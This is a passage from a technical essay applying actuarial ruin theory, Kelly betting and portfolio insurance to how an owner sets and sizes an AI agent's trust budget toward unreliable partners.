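because after a gain the agent has three stakes to lose instead of one. Apart from r = 1, the positive solution for any reciprocation rate p is

r = (−1 + √(1 + 4q/p)) / 2,

which is about 0.457 when p is 0.6. A budget of k stakes therefore runs out with probability 0.457<sup>k</sup>, or about 10% for three stakes and 2% for five.

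To keep this probability below a target δ, the designer should give the agent an allowance of at least ln δ / ln r stakes. For a target of 1% and a reciprocation rate of 0.6, the formula gives 5.9, so the agent needs six stakes, or 1.5 in payoff. The table shows how quickly the requirement grows as partners become less reliable.

| Reciprocation rate | Ruin with three stakes | Ruin with five stakes | Stakes needed for at most 1% |
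|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.9% | 0.04% | 3 |
| 60% | 10% | 2% | 6 |
| 50% | 24% | 9% | 10 |
| 40% | 56% | 38% | 24 |
| 35% | 86% | 78% | 93 |
| 1/3 or less | 100% | 100% | no amount is enough |

At a rate of exactly one third, the agent breaks even on average, since 1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 1 = 0. Its results still fluctuate, though, and without an upward trend, a long enough losing streak eventually empties the budget. Below one third, a larger allowance only delays running out. At 30%, the agent loses a tenth of a stake per round on average, so 100 stakes last about 1,000 rounds.

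If a profitable partner exhausts the budget, it usually does so early. With three stakes and a reciprocation rate of 60%, the agent has a 6.4% chance of exhausting the budget in the first three rounds and a 9.3% chance of doing so within 12. Over an unlimited number of rounds the chance is only 9.6%, because after 12 rounds the budget has usually grown large enough that it is unlikely to run out.

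This protection disappears if the budget can't keep growing. Roman and colleagues' ARCTIC algorithm caps the budget, here at four stakes, so four betrayals in a row are always enough to empty it. Any partner who betrays at random will eventually produce such a run, and the agent will then stop trusting even a profitable one. If the partner reciprocates 60% of the time, an agent that starts with a full budget and can't refill it without trusting will run out after about 60 rounds on average.

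### The insurer's ledger

An insurance company keeps the same kind of account. It starts with some capital, collects premiums and pays claims, and ruin means that its surplus falls below zero. The standard model goes back to the Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg in 1903, and Harald Cramér developed it further in the 1930s. In the Cramér-Lundberg model, the surplus at time t is

R(t) = u + ct − (X<sub>1</sub> + X<sub>2</sub> + … + X<sub>N(t)</sub>).

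Here u is the initial capital, which corresponds to the agent's initial allowance, and c is the premium income per unit of time. The X's are the claim sizes, and N(t) is the number of claims up to time t. Claims arrive at random at an average rate of λ, and their sizes are independent of each other and of when they arrive. This model fits well for a partner who brings in a steady profit and occasionally causes a loss.

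The insurer can survive only if it collects more than it pays out on average, so c must be greater than λ times the average claim. Actuaries call this the net profit condition. If it holds and very large claims are rare enough, Lundberg's inequality says that the probability of ruin, ψ(u), satisfies

ψ(u) ≤ e<sup>−θu</sup>,

where θ, the Lundberg exponent, is the positive solution of

λ(E[e<sup>θX</sup>] − 1) = cθ.

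E[e<sup>θX</sup>] is the average of e<sup>θX</sup> over all possible claim sizes. When θ is larger, each extra unit of capital reduces the risk by more.

*Some applications and methods of large deviations in finance and insurance* explains why this works, using an idea it credits to Gerber. The quantity e<sup>−θR(t)</sup> is close to zero when the insurer is rich and at least 1 when it is ruined. The equation for θ keeps the average of this quantity constant over time. The quantity starts at e<sup>−θu</sup>, so the probability that it ever reaches 1 can't be greater than e<sup>−θu</sup>.

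Suppose that claims arrive once a month on average, their sizes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and the insurer collects 1.25 a month. Then θ is 0.2, and with a capital of 20 the bound on the probability of ruin is 1.8%. *Explicit ruin formulas for models with dependence among risks* (Albrecher, Constantinescu and Loisel, 2011) gives a formula for the exact probability, which is 1.5% here. The bound is slightly too high because the last claim usually takes the insurer's capital well below zero. The agent in the worked case loses exactly one stake at a time, so its budget lands on zero and the bound is exact. Its θ is 0.78 per stake, and e<sup>−0.78</sup> is the 0.457 from before. Each tenfold reduction in its risk of ruin requires about three more stakes in its budget.

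### An empty budget is not bankruptcy

Ruin only stops the agent from extending more trust, whereas it makes an insurer insolvent. Suppose a vending agent has $1,000 in its account and a trust budget of $60, and it pays a new supplier $20 in advance for each order. After three failed deliveries, the trust budget is empty, but the agent still has $940 and can buy from its old supplier.

The agent can also go bankrupt without trusting anyone, because the guaranteed value may be negative, as it is for the first player in Kuhn poker. Sørensen constructs a game in which the strategy with the best guaranteed average never wins a coin. Another strategy loses twice as much per round on average but wins almost half the rounds. A player with plenty of coins whose opponent has only one left will almost always win the match with the second strategy, but never with the first.

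The designer therefore needs a separate calculation for the agent's cash, based on actual payments instead of expected ones. That calculation also depends on what happens when the cash runs out. *Ruin probabilities in the Cramér-Lundberg model with temporarily negative capital* (Aurzada and Buck, 2019) studies insurers that may survive a period below zero. An agent may survive one too if its owner will cover a short-term deficit, but it may not recover if it misses a payment and loses its only shop.

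### Betrayals that come in clusters

The estimates so far assume that each betrayal is independent of the others. Insurers know that this is often false, because many people can be exposed to the same economic, environmental or epidemiological risks (Peralta and Simon, 2020, *Ruin problems for risk processes with dependent phase-type claims*). A supplier who misses one delivery because of a strike will probably miss the next one too.

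Suppose the partner still reciprocates 60% of the time overall, but 80% of the time after reciprocating and only 30% of the time after a betrayal. The agent's average gain per round is the same as before, but the chance that it exhausts a budget of three stakes rises from 10% to 31%, and a budget of five stakes from 2% to 18%. To bring the risk down to 1%, the agent would need 16 stakes instead of six.

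The effect can be smaller. Nass, Mpungu and colleagues (2026), in *Lie point symmetry analysis of a dependent jump-diffusion risk model*, examined an insurer whose next claim arrives at a different rate after a large claim than after a small one. In their numerical example, this dependence lowered the Lundberg exponent by up to about 8% compared with independent claims at the same average rate. With an 8% reduction, a ruin probability estimated at 1% would actually be about 1.4%, and one estimated at one in a million would be about three in a million. A designer who knows only the average reciprocation rate can't tell whether the effect is large or small without looking at the order in which betrayals occurred.

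Dependence also matters when an agent has several partners. *Multivariate Ruin in Lévy-driven Insurance Risk Models under Heavy Tails* (2026) considers insurers that put part of their capital into a common fund to cover each other's deficits. An agent could pool its allowances in the same way. If it allows three stakes for each of two independent partners who reciprocate 60% of the time, there is an 18% chance that at least one allowance will run out through bad luck. Pooling the six stakes reduces the chance of running out to 0.9%.

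But if one of the two partners always betrays and the agent alternates between them, the pool is certain to run out, because the agent loses one stake to the dishonest partner for every 0.8 it gains on average from the honest one. With separate budgets, it would lose three stakes to the dishonest partner and have a 90% chance of keeping the honest one. Pooling helps against independent bad luck, but it lets one bad partner use up the trust set aside for the others.

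### A single very large loss

Lundberg's bound also requires very large losses to be rare. For a heavy-tailed distribution, E[e<sup>θX</sup>] is infinite for every positive θ, so the equation for the exponent has no solution, as *Ruin Probabilities for Risk Process in a Regime Switching Environment* (2021) notes. Ruin then typically comes from one very large loss instead of a series of ordinary ones.

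Beck, Blath and Scheutzow (2013), in *A new class of large claim size distributions*, state the standard result for an important class of heavy-tailed losses. For large u, the probability of ruin is roughly

(1/m) × ∫<sub>u</sub><sup>∞</sup> P(X > y) dy,

where m is the insurer's average profit between one claim and the next. Take the earlier insurer, which makes an average profit of 0.25 per claim, and keep the average claim at 1, but let the chance of a claim above x be (1 + x/2)<sup>−3</sup>. With a capital of 100, this approximation gives a ruin probability of 0.15%. With exponential claims, the probability would be less than two in a billion. Doubling the capital to 200 reduces the 0.15% only to about 0.04%.

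A correctly measured stake is the most that the agent can lose in a round, so losses can't be heavy-tailed. Heavy tails arise when the stake leaves out some possible losses. For example, if the agent gives a supplier access to customer records to arrange a $20 delivery, the possible loss is much more than $20. A larger allowance helps little in this case. The designer has to limit what the partner can access so that losses can't exceed the stake.

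### When the reciprocation rate is unknown

Usually the agent doesn't know its partner's reciprocation rate. Albrecher and colleagues handle an unknown parameter in the insurance model by calculating the ruin probability for each possible value and averaging the results, weighted by how likely each value is. Some values may violate the net profit condition, which makes ruin certain. The overall ruin probability is therefore at least the probability that the true value is one of these, however much capital the insurer has.

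Suppose that 90% of suppliers reciprocate 60% of the time and the other 10% never do. With five stakes, the agent's chance of ruin is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02 ≈ 12%.

With ten stakes, the chance of ruin is still just over 10%, and even a thousand stakes wouldn't bring it below 10%. A designer who used only the average reciprocation rate of 54% would estimate 5% for five stakes and 0.25% for ten. If the agent considers every reciprocation rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, its chance of ruin is at least one third.

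The uncertainty also means that, from the agent's point of view, betrayals are not independent. Each one makes it more likely that the partner is bad, and so that more betrayals will follow. These figures are for an agent that keeps trusting until its budget is empty, but an agent that learns from experience can stop sooner and keep the rest.

### Odds for bad luck, guarantees for bad faith

These estimates don't apply to a partner that chooses when to betray. A partner that wants to empty a budget of five stakes can do so in five rounds, so the probability of running out is 100% instead of 2%. A good record doesn't rule this out, since the partner may have built it up on purpose.

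Sørensen studies zero-sum games in which the player can guarantee a positive average gain, and shows that the player can limit the risk of ruin whatever the opponent does. He replaces the average over claims in Lundberg's equation with the worst that any opponent can do, and solves for a number α below 1. A player who starts with c coins can then survive with probability at least 1 − α<sup>c</sup>. If the player can guarantee a 55% chance of winning one coin in each round, and otherwise loses one, α is 0.82 and starting with 20 coins limits the risk of ruin to 1.8%.

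This could help a designer choose a cash reserve for an agent whose safe strategy makes money on average. It can't protect a trust budget, because that budget grows only when the agent earns more than the guaranteed value. If the partner always betrays, the agent loses a stake every time it trusts.

The worst-case guarantee from the earlier sections needs no assumption about the partner, so the owner should use it to set the maximum allowance. Ruin probabilities are useful for choosing an amount within that limit when the agent has many similar partners, good records of their behaviour and little reason to think they are adapting to it. Suppose the owner can accept a loss of 1.25 per partner, which is five stakes. The agent will then give up on about 2% of partners who reciprocate 60% of the time, and 38% of those who reciprocate 40% of the time. If that is too many, the agent can use smaller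 stakes or reduce them as its budget shrinks. If the estimated rates are wrong, the agent may lose more good partners than expected, but its expected loss to each partner will still be at most 1.25.

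## What share of the gains should be staked at once?

A trust budget sets the most an agent may risk in the next round, but an agent that always risks that much will almost certainly lose it. Take the partner from the ruin calculations, who reciprocates 60% of the time, and suppose again that the agent gains twice its stake if the partner reciprocates and loses the stake if not. An agent that stakes its whole budget every time triples it after each success, so the average budget grows by 80% per round and reaches 357 times the starting amount after ten rounds. But the agent loses its whole budget unless the partner reciprocates all ten times, and the chance of that is 0.6%.

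Stakes can also be too small. Thorp (2006) points out in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* that a gambler who always makes the minimum bet minimises the chance of ruin, but also the expected gain. In 1956, John Kelly of Bell Labs proposed an intermediate strategy of staking a fixed share of the current bankroll, so that stakes grow after wins and shrink after losses. Thorp learned of the idea from Claude Shannon in 1960 and used it to size his bets when counting cards at blackjack.

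### The Kelly fraction

Suppose the agent stakes a share f of its trust budget in each round, and a success brings in b times the stake. A success multiplies the budget by 1 + bf, and a betrayal multiplies it by 1 − f. The order makes no difference, so S successes and F betrayals multiply the budget by

(1 + bf)<sup>S</sup> (1 − f)<sup>F</sup>.

Over a long relationship, the share of successes approaches the partner's reciprocation rate p. The logarithm of the budget therefore grows per round by about

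g(f) = p ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

The Kelly fraction is the f that makes this growth rate as high as possible. At the maximum, the derivative of g is zero, which means that

pb / (1 + bf) = (1 − p) / (1 − f).

Solving for f gives

f = p − (1 − p)/b.

With p = 0.6 and b = 2, the Kelly fraction is 0.6 − 0.4/2 = 0.4. The table compares it with other shares. The last column shows what a budget of 1 becomes after 100 rounds with exactly 60 successes.

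| Share staked | Growth per round, g | Budget after 60 successes and 40 betrayals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (half the Kelly fraction) | 0.113 | 78,000 |
| 0.4 (the Kelly fraction) | 0.148 | 2.8 million |
| 0.8 (double the Kelly fraction) | −0.070 | 0.0009 |
| 1 | minus infinity | 0 |

If an agent stakes 80% every round, its budget shrinks towards nothing in almost every long sequence of rounds, even though each bet is favourable and the average budget grows by 64% per round. The average is high only because of a few extremely lucky sequences. With these odds, the long-run growth rate turns negative at a share of just under 75%.

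The agent should therefore stake less than its whole surplus, though the surplus is a sensible upper limit. The worst-case guarantee holds for any stake up to that limit, so staking less doesn't reduce safety. *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the Kelly fraction is always lower than the probability of winning, however large the payoff. An agent that sees a 60% chance of reciprocation should never stake more than 60% of its surplus, even if a success would multiply the stake a thousandfold.

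According to Thorp, a Kelly bettor's wealth in the long run exceeds that of a bettor with any essentially different strategy by an ever larger factor, and the Kelly bettor reaches a distant target sooner on average. But these advantages can take a very long time to appear. For a coin that comes up heads 51% of the time, the Kelly fraction is 2%. After 10,000 tosses, a Kelly bettor has only about a 69% chance of being ahead of someone who stakes 1%.

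A trust budget can't grow exponentially for long, because the game limits how much the agent can stake. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent can't risk more than 0.25 per round. With a Kelly fraction of 0.4, it should trust fully whenever its budget is at least 0.625. Below that, it should trust less, for example by placing smaller orders. Above that level, the budget grows by a steady amount per round and never reaches the millions shown in the table. The Kelly fraction matters mostly when the budget is small, at the start or after a series of betrayals.

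With fixed stakes, a budget of three stakes had a 10% chance of running out. If the agent instead stakes a share of what is left, its budget never reaches zero, although it can become too small to be useful. A supplier's minimum order makes real ruin possible again, but Thorp notes that the chance is negligible if the minimum is small compared with the initial budget.

### How far the budget can fall

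Kelly betting is still very risky. At the Kelly fraction, the average of 1/budget stays constant from round to round. In the example, a success divides the budget's inverse by 1.8 and a betrayal divides it by 0.6, and

0.6/1.8 + 0.4/0.6 = 1.

The argument behind Lundberg's inequality also applies here. If the budget ever fell to a share x of its starting value, the inverse of the budget would rise to 1/x times its own starting value. The average of the inverse can stay constant only if the probability of this is at most x. A Kelly bettor's chance of ever losing half the bankroll is therefore at most 50%.

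Thorp's standard approximation treats the bankroll as changing continuously, which is accurate when each bet is small. If c is the bettor's stake as a multiple of the Kelly stake, the chance of ever falling to a share x of the starting bankroll is

x<sup>2/c − 1</sup>.

The growth rate in this approximation is c(2 − c) times the maximum.

| Stake compared with Kelly | Growth compared with Kelly | Chance of ever halving | Chance of ever losing 90% |
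|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 44% | 0.8% | under 0.001% |
| Half | 75% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| Full | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| One and a half times | 75% | 79% | 46% |
| Double | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Staking half the Kelly amount reduces growth by a quarter and cuts the chance of ever falling to half the starting sum from 50% to 12.5%. Staking one and a half times the Kelly amount reduces growth by the same amount but makes large losses more likely, so growth is never a good reason to do it. Thorp reports that most cautious gamblers and investors who use the Kelly criterion stake less than the full Kelly amount because they find its losses uncomfortably frequent.

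These are the chances of falling below the starting amount, but falls from a later peak can be far more severe. *On Kelly Betting* (2017) considers a coin that comes up heads 99% of the time and pays even money. The Kelly fraction is 98%, so a single tail loses 98% of the bankroll, and the chance of at least one tail in 252 tosses is 92%. The bettor may still be ahead of the starting amount after such a loss, since six earlier heads in a row would have multiplied the bankroll by 60.

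Less extreme odds can also lead to large falls. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that shifts its probabilities slightly towards Rock gains twice what it risks if it has correctly predicted Scissors. If it is right half the time, the Kelly fraction is 25%. *Risk averse fractional trading using the current drawdown* (2016) simulated a coin-tossing game with the same odds. With 25% of the bankroll staked on each toss, the bankroll at one point fell about 99% from its peak. With 16% staked, the worst fall was still about 95%, but falls of more than 80% became rare.

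An owner who knows how large a loss is acceptable can build this into the calculation. Busseti, Ryu and Boyd (2016), in *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling*, call fractional Kelly an ad hoc method. They instead maximise growth subject to a limit on the risk, for instance that the chance of ever losing more than 30% of the starting bankroll must be below 10%. Computing this chance exactly is hard, so they use a simpler condition that guarantees it. The average of the bankroll raised to the power −λ must not increase, where here

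λ = ln 0.1 / ln 0.7 ≈ 6.46.

In the example with p = 0.6 and b = 2, the highest share that satisfies the condition is 10.6%, about a quarter of the Kelly fraction. The growth rate is then 0.071 per round, just under half the maximum.

A risk limit may not change which bets are worth making. *Risk-Constrained Kelly for Mutually Exclusive Outcomes* (2026) considers a bettor who can back several outcomes of one event, such as the horses in a race, at a bookmaker's usual odds. Under fairly general conditions, the bettor backs the same outcomes with the limit as without it and changes only the amounts staked.

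### When the estimate is wrong

The agent has to estimate its partner's reciprocation rate, p, and small errors can matter a great deal when profit margins are thin. Suppose a delivered order earns 10% of what the agent paid in advance, and a failed one loses the whole payment. The agent then makes money only if the supplier delivers more than 91% of the time. Above that rate, each percentage point increase in p raises the Kelly fraction by 11 percentage points.

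If the agent believes the supplier delivers 96% of orders but the true figure is 93%, it stakes 56% of its budget instead of 23%. Its budget then shrinks by about 0.7% per round in the long run, even though trading with this supplier is profitable. If the agent halves its stake to 28%, the budget grows by 0.27% per round, close to the best possible 0.29%.

Experienced gamblers allow for errors in their estimates. In 1994, Thorp tested a sports betting system with a $50,000 bankroll and made $123,000 in 101 days of betting. He used conservative estimates of his advantage because betting too much costs more than betting too little. According to *KellyBench* (2026), a paper introducing a benchmark for AI systems on betting markets, the horse-racing bettor Bill Benter used fractional Kelly to make his results less sensitive to estimation errors.

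Jiayu Li (2026), in *The Axiomatic Trader*, calculates how much smaller the stake should be. Some trading strategies really are profitable and others only look profitable in past data. Let s² be the variance of the true advantages across all the strategies a trader might consider, and τ² the variance of the error in estimating each one. The trader should then stake

s² / (s² + τ²)

times the Kelly amount that the raw estimate suggests. If the errors vary as much as the true advantages do, the best stake is half Kelly. A trader who stakes the full Kelly amount in that case can expect no growth at all, and if the errors are any larger, the trader can expect to lose money.

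Li relates this to how much a trader tries to learn from limited data. A more complex model has more quantities to estimate, so its errors are larger. Li defines an "information budget" for the complexity that the data can support, and shows that a trader who has used a share κ of it should stake at most 1/(1 + κ) of the Kelly amount. A trader who has used the whole budget should therefore stake at most half the Kelly amount. Li's model assumes small, normally distributed advantages, which fits financial markets better than a supplier who may disappear.

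For a supplier like that, an agent that is unsure of p can maximise its expected log growth by using the average value of p, because the growth rate g(f) is linear in p. In the earlier market, 90% of suppliers reciprocate 60% of the time, 10% never do, and successes bring in twice the stake. The average p for a new supplier is 0.54, which gives a Kelly fraction of 31%. A single success rules out the type that never reciprocates and raises the fraction to 40%. If the supplier betrays the agent from the start, the fraction drops to 20% after one betrayal and 3% after two, and after three the agent stops trusting the supplier. An agent that meets a supplier who never reciprocates therefore stops with 53% of its budget left.

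An agent that instead used the observed frequency would stake everything after a single success, because every order so far had arrived. Averaging over the possible suppliers already corrects for this, so the agent shouldn't also halve the stake for the same uncertainty. Li gives a similar warning about estimates a trader has already lowered. A further reduction makes sense only for other reasons, such as doubts about the 90% and 10% or an owner who dislikes large losses.

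### Betting without knowing the odds

In online learning, where an algorithm makes decisions one at a time and learns from the results, researchers have developed staking rules that need no initial estimate of p. In *coin betting*, a bettor starts with an endowment ε and stakes part of the current wealth on heads or tails at even odds. The coin doesn't have to follow any probabilities, and an adversary may choose how it lands. *Coin Betting and Parameter-Free Online Learning* (Orabona and Pál, 2016) shows how to turn a good betting rule into a learning algorithm.

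A simple rule, named after Krichevsky and Trofimov, is to stake this share of current wealth in each round:

(heads so far − tails so far) / number of the round.

The bettor bets on heads if the result is positive and on tails if it is negative. The bettor stakes nothing in the first round, half in the second, and two thirds in the third if the first two tosses were both heads. The share never reaches 1 and the bettor never borrows, so the total loss can't exceed ε.

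The possible gain is much larger. If 70 out of 100 tosses come up heads, the rule turns 1 into about 300, whatever the order of heads and tails. The best fixed share, 40%, would have produced about 3,700, but the bettor could have identified it only after the tosses. The ratio between the two fortunes, roughly 12.5 here, grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, while both fortunes grow exponentially, so the rule's growth rate approaches that of the best fixed share. *Black-Box Reductions for Parameter-free Online Learning in Banach Spaces* (Cutkosky and Orabona, 2018) uses another learning algorithm to choose the share.

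*Parameter-free Gradient Temporal Difference Learning* (2021) explains that guaranteeing a bettor high wealth amounts to guaranteeing a learning algorithm low regret. Researchers use this to avoid tuning the algorithm's step size, which determines how strongly it reacts to each result. For an agent dealing with strangers, ε corresponds to the initial allowance. The agent is more restricted than the bettor, though, because it can bet on a partner's honesty but usually not on a betrayal.

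The bettor can still lose everything despite the bound on the loss. If 50 of the 100 tosses are heads, the Krichevsky-Trofimov bettor keeps about 8% of the endowment, and with 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, under 1%. Wang, Agrawal and Ramdas (2026), in *Almost sure null bankruptcy of testing-by-betting strategies*, prove that when outcomes are random and the bettor has no edge, the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule, universal portfolios and several other popular rules lose everything in the long run with probability one. Under all of these rules, the bettor's wealth also grows without limit when there is an edge to exploit.

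They explain why with a simple test. A bettor with no edge who never loses everything on a single bet goes bankrupt exactly when the squares of the staked shares add up to infinity. The Krichevsky-Trofimov share typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n rounds, so its squares shrink in proportion to 1/n and slowly add up to infinity. A bettor whose shares shrank in proportion to 1/n would avoid bankruptcy but gain less from a real edge.

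A bettor can also survive by keeping some money out of the game. If a bettor sets aside 20% of the endowment and uses one of these rules with the rest, they eventually lose the 80% in a game without an edge but keep the 20%. If there is an edge, their wealth grows at the same rate as if they had put in everything, but they end up with about 80% as much. Wang, Agrawal and Ramdas treat this as a reason to drop the reserve, since they want tests that gather evidence as fast as possible, but an owner may well prefer to keep it.

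An agent has no edge when its partner reciprocates just often enough for the agent to break even. It can then lose its whole allowance, as it does with fixed stakes.

### Does won money count differently?

A trust budget treats the agent's gains as acceptable to lose. Thaler and Johnson (1990), in *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even*, observed the same attitude in people. In experiments with real money, their subjects took more risks after a gain, as if playing with the casino's money. After a loss, they particularly liked bets that offered a chance to break even. Thaler and Johnson contrast this with standard decision theory, under which people should consider only what can still happen.

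*How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking?* finds a similar pattern in the records of individual racetrack bettors. They place riskier bets after gains and mostly spend the money they have won. After losses they bet more safely, and although they like to break even, they don't necessarily take bigger risks to do so.

A Kelly bettor would object that a dollar has the same value wherever it came from. Suppose two vending agents have $1,000 each, and $60 of one agent's money is surplus from earlier deals, while the other has no surplus. Both believe that a new supplier has a 60% chance of reciprocating, which would earn them a profit of twice the stake. If each applies the Kelly fraction to its total wealth, both pay $400 in advance. Under the trust rule, the first may pay at most $60 and the second nothing. Past deliveries are evidence about the supplier, but a Kelly bettor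 uses them to estimate the chance of reciprocation, and the two agents already agree on that chance.

The rule can also allow too large a stake. If $900 of an agent's $1,000 is surplus, the rule lets the agent stake all $900. That is more than twice the Kelly stake, and an agent that kept staking the same share of its total wealth would lose money in the long run.

The objection is correct for people who bet their own money at odds they know. But an owner who delegates to an AI agent can't easily check the agent's estimate of p. Suppose the supplier never delivers, and the agent doesn't revise its estimate. If it stakes 40% of total wealth on each order, $78 is left after five orders. If the owner instead gives it a $60 allowance and it stakes 40% of what remains of it each time, the owner still has $945. The allowance limits the loss to $60, and the owner can check that limit without knowing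 anything about the supplier.

The case for a limit is even stronger against an adversary. The Kelly formula and the ruin probabilities don't apply to a partner who chooses when to betray, but the floor still does.

These arguments support a protected floor, but they don't show that the floor should be exactly what the agent would have without its past gains. The floor can also depend on the owner's total wealth. An owner with $1,000 who can spare $300 can set the floor at $700 and give the agent an initial allowance of $300. At a Kelly fraction of 0.4, the agent's first order would be $120. This is less than the $400 of the full $1,000 that a Kelly bettor would stake, but it lets the agent start before it has made any gains.

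### Portfolio insurance

Investors have used a rule of this kind for decades under the name of constant-proportion portfolio insurance (CPPI). *Value-at-Risk-Based Portfolio Insurance* (2023) sets out the standard version. The investor chooses a floor, which is the least the portfolio may be worth. The difference between the portfolio's value and the floor is the "cushion", and the investor puts

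multiplier × cushion

into the risky asset and the rest into a safe one. If the value falls to the floor, everything goes into the safe asset.

Suppose a portfolio of $1,000 has a floor of $900 and a multiplier of 4. The cushion is $100, so the investor buys $400 of shares. If the shares fall by 10%, then ignoring interest on the safe asset, the portfolio is worth $960, the cushion is $60, and the investor reduces the shareholding to $240. If they rise by 10%, the cushion is $140 and the investor increases the shareholding to $560. The cushion corresponds to the trust budget, and like the agent, the investor takes more risk after gains.

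This may not be the mistake that Thaler and Johnson describe. *On the optimal design of a new class of proportional portfolio insurance* (2024) explains that the best multiplier maximises the expected utility of the final cushion while keeping the cushion from going negative. For an investor with logarithmic utility, that means applying the Kelly criterion to the money above the floor. An investor who needs the $900 for rent and values only what is left over is therefore acting consistently. Without such a reason for the floor, the Kelly bettor's objection still applies.

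A gambler playing with house money usually has no fixed floor and treats recent winnings as free to spend. An owner can avoid this by setting the floor in advance and changing it only by a stated rule. In time-invariant portfolio protection, which *lCARE* (2020) uses as a test case, the floor rises with the portfolio. An owner could similarly lock in half of the highest surplus an agent has reached. If the surplus reached $200, the agent could then lose at most $100 of it. Repeatedly locking in gains slows the budget's growth, unlike setting aside a reserve once.

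Portfolio insurance can fail because of gap risk, which *lCARE* attributes to large price falls that happen before the manager can adjust the portfolio. A multiplier of 4 is safe only if the shares can't lose more than 25% of their value at once, because a fall of that size uses up the whole cushion. A sudden fall of 30% leaves the portfolio $20 below its floor.

Stopping early does little to reduce the expected loss. *Efficient Pricing of CPPI using Markov Operators* (2009) calculated the effect of selling all the risky assets once the cushion becomes thin. Selling at a cushion of 15% reduced the share of cases that ended below the floor from 5.7% to 2.1%, but the expected loss only from 1.05% to 0.88%. Most of the expected loss came from sudden large falls while the cushion was still thick.

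An agent can avoid gap risk if it measures each stake by the most it could lose and never commits more than its budget before it can reconsider. Several prepaid orders from one supplier count as a single stake until they arrive, because they may all fail before the agent can react. If the agent has a budget of $60 and pays $24 for each of three orders before any of them arrives, it has $72 at risk, which is over its budget even though each order on its own equals the Kelly stake.

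### When the agent should play safer while ahead

Under both the Kelly criterion and portfolio insurance, the stake grows with the gains. This suits an owner who always wants more growth, but not one who needs to reach a particular target. *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization* also points out that the Kelly criterion isn't optimal for every investor, even in the long run.

In an extreme example from Thorp, a bettor with one unit who needs 1,024 after ten even-money bets has to stake everything each time, because any other plan is certain to fail. A bettor who has 18 units and needs 20 has to stake only 2, and has no reason to bet again if that bet wins.

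*Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (Taga, Oymak and Shekhar, 2026) studies the cases in between. Its bettor is a statistical test that has to multiply its starting wealth by a set factor before the data run out, for instance by 20 for a 5% significance level. The paper shows that a bettor roughly on schedule should stay close to the Kelly stake most of the time. A bettor that has fallen behind can do better by betting more, and one that is ahead of schedule can do better by betting less. Likewise, an agent whose owner needs a $500 surplus by the end of the month should take fewer risks as it gets close to that amount. Once the surplus reaches $500, the owner can raise the floor to lock it in.

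A player who cares only about winning a match also has reason to protect a lead. *Can a Weaker Player Win?* (Anselmi and Gaujal, 2026) describes a chess player with two styles. When she attacks, she wins 45% of her games and loses 55%. When she defends, she wins 10%, loses 15% and draws the rest. She loses more games than she wins with either style, and any plan for a two-game match that ignores the result of the first game leaves her more likely to lose the match than to win it.

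But she can attack in the first game, then defend if she won it and attack again if she lost. Her chance of winning the match is

0.45 × (0.10 + 0.75) = 38.25%,

and her chance of losing it is 0.55 × 0.55 = 30.25%. She comes out ahead because the size of the win doesn't matter, so she gives up nothing by avoiding further risk after winning the first game. An agent that used its gains to fund larger risks would do the opposite.

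In a long match, the player's chances depend on how safe the defence is. If defending always led to a draw, she could attack until she was one game ahead and then draw every remaining game. She would get ahead at some point with 82% probability, and so win most matches. If defending instead led to some draws but also to wins and losses in equal numbers, random swings would eventually erase her lead, and the same plan would lose more matches than it won. With the original defence, which loses slightly more often than it wins, even the best plan almost always loses a very long match.

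## Can a cautious start prevent cooperation altogether?

Sizing rules such as the Kelly fraction can't help an agent whose trust budget starts empty. When two such agents meet in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each waits for a surplus that the other never provides, so both defect in every round. Even if each is convinced that the other would return its trust, the rule forbids either of them to go first. Roman and colleagues accept that cooperation can't be completely safe.

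A small allowance for one of the two agents is enough to prevent deadlock, provided each can see how much the other is cooperating. If one agent starts with 0.01 and the other with nothing, and both always use their whole budget, they cooperate fully from round 6. But if cooperation is all or nothing, such a small allowance leaves a 96% chance of permanent deadlock.

With some partners, an agent also cannot recover from a cautious first move. A player who follows a grim trigger strategy cooperates until the other side defects once, and then defects forever. Against this partner, an agent without an allowance defects in round 1 and gains a surplus of 0.75. That is enough to cover three full cooperative moves, but the partner answers each with a defection. The agent ends up with 25 after 100 rounds. It would have earned 74.5 with a tit-for-tat partner, who starts cooperating again once the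 agent cooperates.

Maor and Solan (2018), in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, ask how confident a player must be to cooperate with a partner who may be of this kind. Their payoffs are four times those used here, which doesn't affect the answer. The partner either follows grim trigger or always defects. If γ is the player's discount factor, cooperating pays when the probability of a grim-trigger partner is at least

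(1 − γ) / (2γ).

At a discount factor of 0.5, the player needs to be 50% sure that the partner would cooperate. At 0.9, 5.6% is enough, because a patient player loses more by missing a long period of cooperation. Below 1/3, the player should defect even if certain that the partner would cooperate.

But the partner is doing the same calculation. It cooperates only if it is confident enough in the player, which requires it to believe that the player is confident enough in the partner, and so on without end. So two patient players who would both like to cooperate may both defect because each doubts the other.

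### No algorithm suits every partner

An agent that learns from experience might be expected to find its way to cooperation eventually. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, prove that no algorithm can do this with every partner. They call the learner Alice and her partner Bob, and begin with a game in which Alice has these payoffs:

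| | Bob plays b1 | Bob plays b2 | Bob plays b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice plays a1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Alice plays a2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Bob follows one of two grim-trigger strategies. In the first, he plays b1 as long as Alice plays a1, and switches to b3 forever if she ever plays a2. In the second, he plays b2 as long as she plays a2, and switches to b3 forever if she ever plays a1. Alice could earn 2 per round against either strategy if she knew which one he was using. But she has to move before she can find out, and the wrong move leaves her with 1 per round from then on. The best she can do is pick an action at random and stick to it, which gives her a long-run average of 3/2.

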